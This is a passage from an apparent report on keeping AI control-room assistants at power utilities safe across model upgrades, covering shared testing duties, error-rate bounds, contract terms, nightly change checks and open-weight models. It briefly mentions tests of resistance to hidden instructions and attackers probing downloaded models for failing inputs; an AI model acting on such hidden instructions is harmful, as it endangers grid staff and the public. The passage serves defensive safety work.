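| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Developer | Repeat on the new version |
| Audit of the developer's security and management | Outside auditor | Mostly still holds, if the procedures are the same |
| Tests of the program that independently checks each switching action | Utility | Still hold, if the program receives the new model's answers in the same format |
| Trials on recorded disturbances | Software firm, with the utility's own cases | Repeat |
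| Response times, and resistance to hidden instructions | Software firm | Repeat |
| How often staff catch mistakes | Utility | Repeat, with mistakes typical of the new model |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sensibly recommends dividing the work so that each organisation takes on the tasks for which it has much better information or ability than the others. The developer can test whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but only the utility can observe its own night shift at work. The software firm could run the common tests once for all its customers.

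Suppose the company has time for only 1,000 trials of the new model, and none produces dangerous advice. The 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous advice is then 0.3%, or 219 of the 73,000 recommendations made each year. If staff still miss no more than 1% of the dangerous ones, up to about 2.2 a year could get through, compared with 0.2 under the old safety case. The new model may well be safer than the old one, but this figure is higher because the company has only a tenth as much evidence about it.

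The staff may also miss more than 1%, because they learned to spot the old model's mistakes and a better model may make fewer but more convincing ones. The company should plant real errors collected from the new model's trials. It should also ask each important question several times. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which asking only once missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed.

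### What the contract has to include

If the company needs two weeks to test a new model on recorded disturbances, six for simulator sessions, and four to run it beside the old model without anyone acting on the new one's advice, it needs at least 12 weeks' notice of a change, with both versions available throughout. If the model changed every four months, the company would be testing replacements about 70% of the time. It should therefore ask the supplier to keep each version available for at least a year, so that it can skip some new versions.

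Besides freezing the version's name, the contract should freeze the instructions, tools and filters around the model, or require notice before anyone changes them. It must allow an exception for emergencies, because a developer may need to block an attack the same day. In that case the supplier should tell the control room at once, and staff should stop relying on the assistant until it passes a short test.

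The company can check for unannounced changes itself by asking the assistant the same 200 varied questions every night. If a change spoiled 1% of answers at random, the chance of catching it on the first night would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run continuous automated checks on fast-changing systems, review them after each major release or serious incident, and periodically examine things that change more slowly, such as management.

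The supplier should keep the old version ready for some weeks after the switch and show that it can restore that version quickly. Rolling back can also introduce errors. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution*, returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct grades, whereas the upgrade had lost only 6.7% of the older model's. Staff who rely on the newer model's abilities would need a warning before a rollback.

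The utility usually buys from the software firm, so these promises are worth little unless the developer has made the same ones to the firm. Small utilities could negotiate them as a group, or a regulator could require standard terms. No contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June, so control room staff still have to practise working without their assistant.

### Is an open-weight model the answer?

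A utility could avoid forced replacements by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It can keep the same file indefinitely and use a digital fingerprint to check that nobody has altered it. Evaluators can examine the model's internal workings and compare two versions without a deadline.

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, and a criminal could publish a doctored copy under a familiar name. A utility can use a fingerprint to confirm that it has the file the developer published, but not that the file is sound. Attackers can also download the same model, search for inputs that make it fail, and then try them on the utility. Inputs that work will keep working for as long as the utility keeps the model.

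The utility also takes over work that the developer of a hosted model would do, such as maintaining filters, watching for misuse and repairing faults. It may receive less documentation, because EU law exempts developers of some open-source models from having to inform companies that build on those models. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Even an unchanged model needs new tests when the utility builds a line or rewrites a procedure. The utility may also compress the model to fit its computers, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely. In *Alteron* (2026), a pilot study of much simpler programs that sort text, this kind of compression caused only one flagged loss of behaviour. That is mildly encouraging, but a utility should still test the compressed version because its staff will use that version.

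A frozen open-weight model seems the better choice for control-room advice at a large utility with the staff to maintain it. The model would read mostly the company's own alarms, so attackers would have few ways to feed it harmful inputs, and the independent calculation would catch many of its mistakes. The case is weaker for an assistant that reads emails from strangers, because quick repairs matter more there than stability. A small utility could pay a specialist firm to run an open-weight model and keep it unchanged. If that firm failed, another could run the same file, but the utility would still have to test the new firm's instructions, tools and filters.
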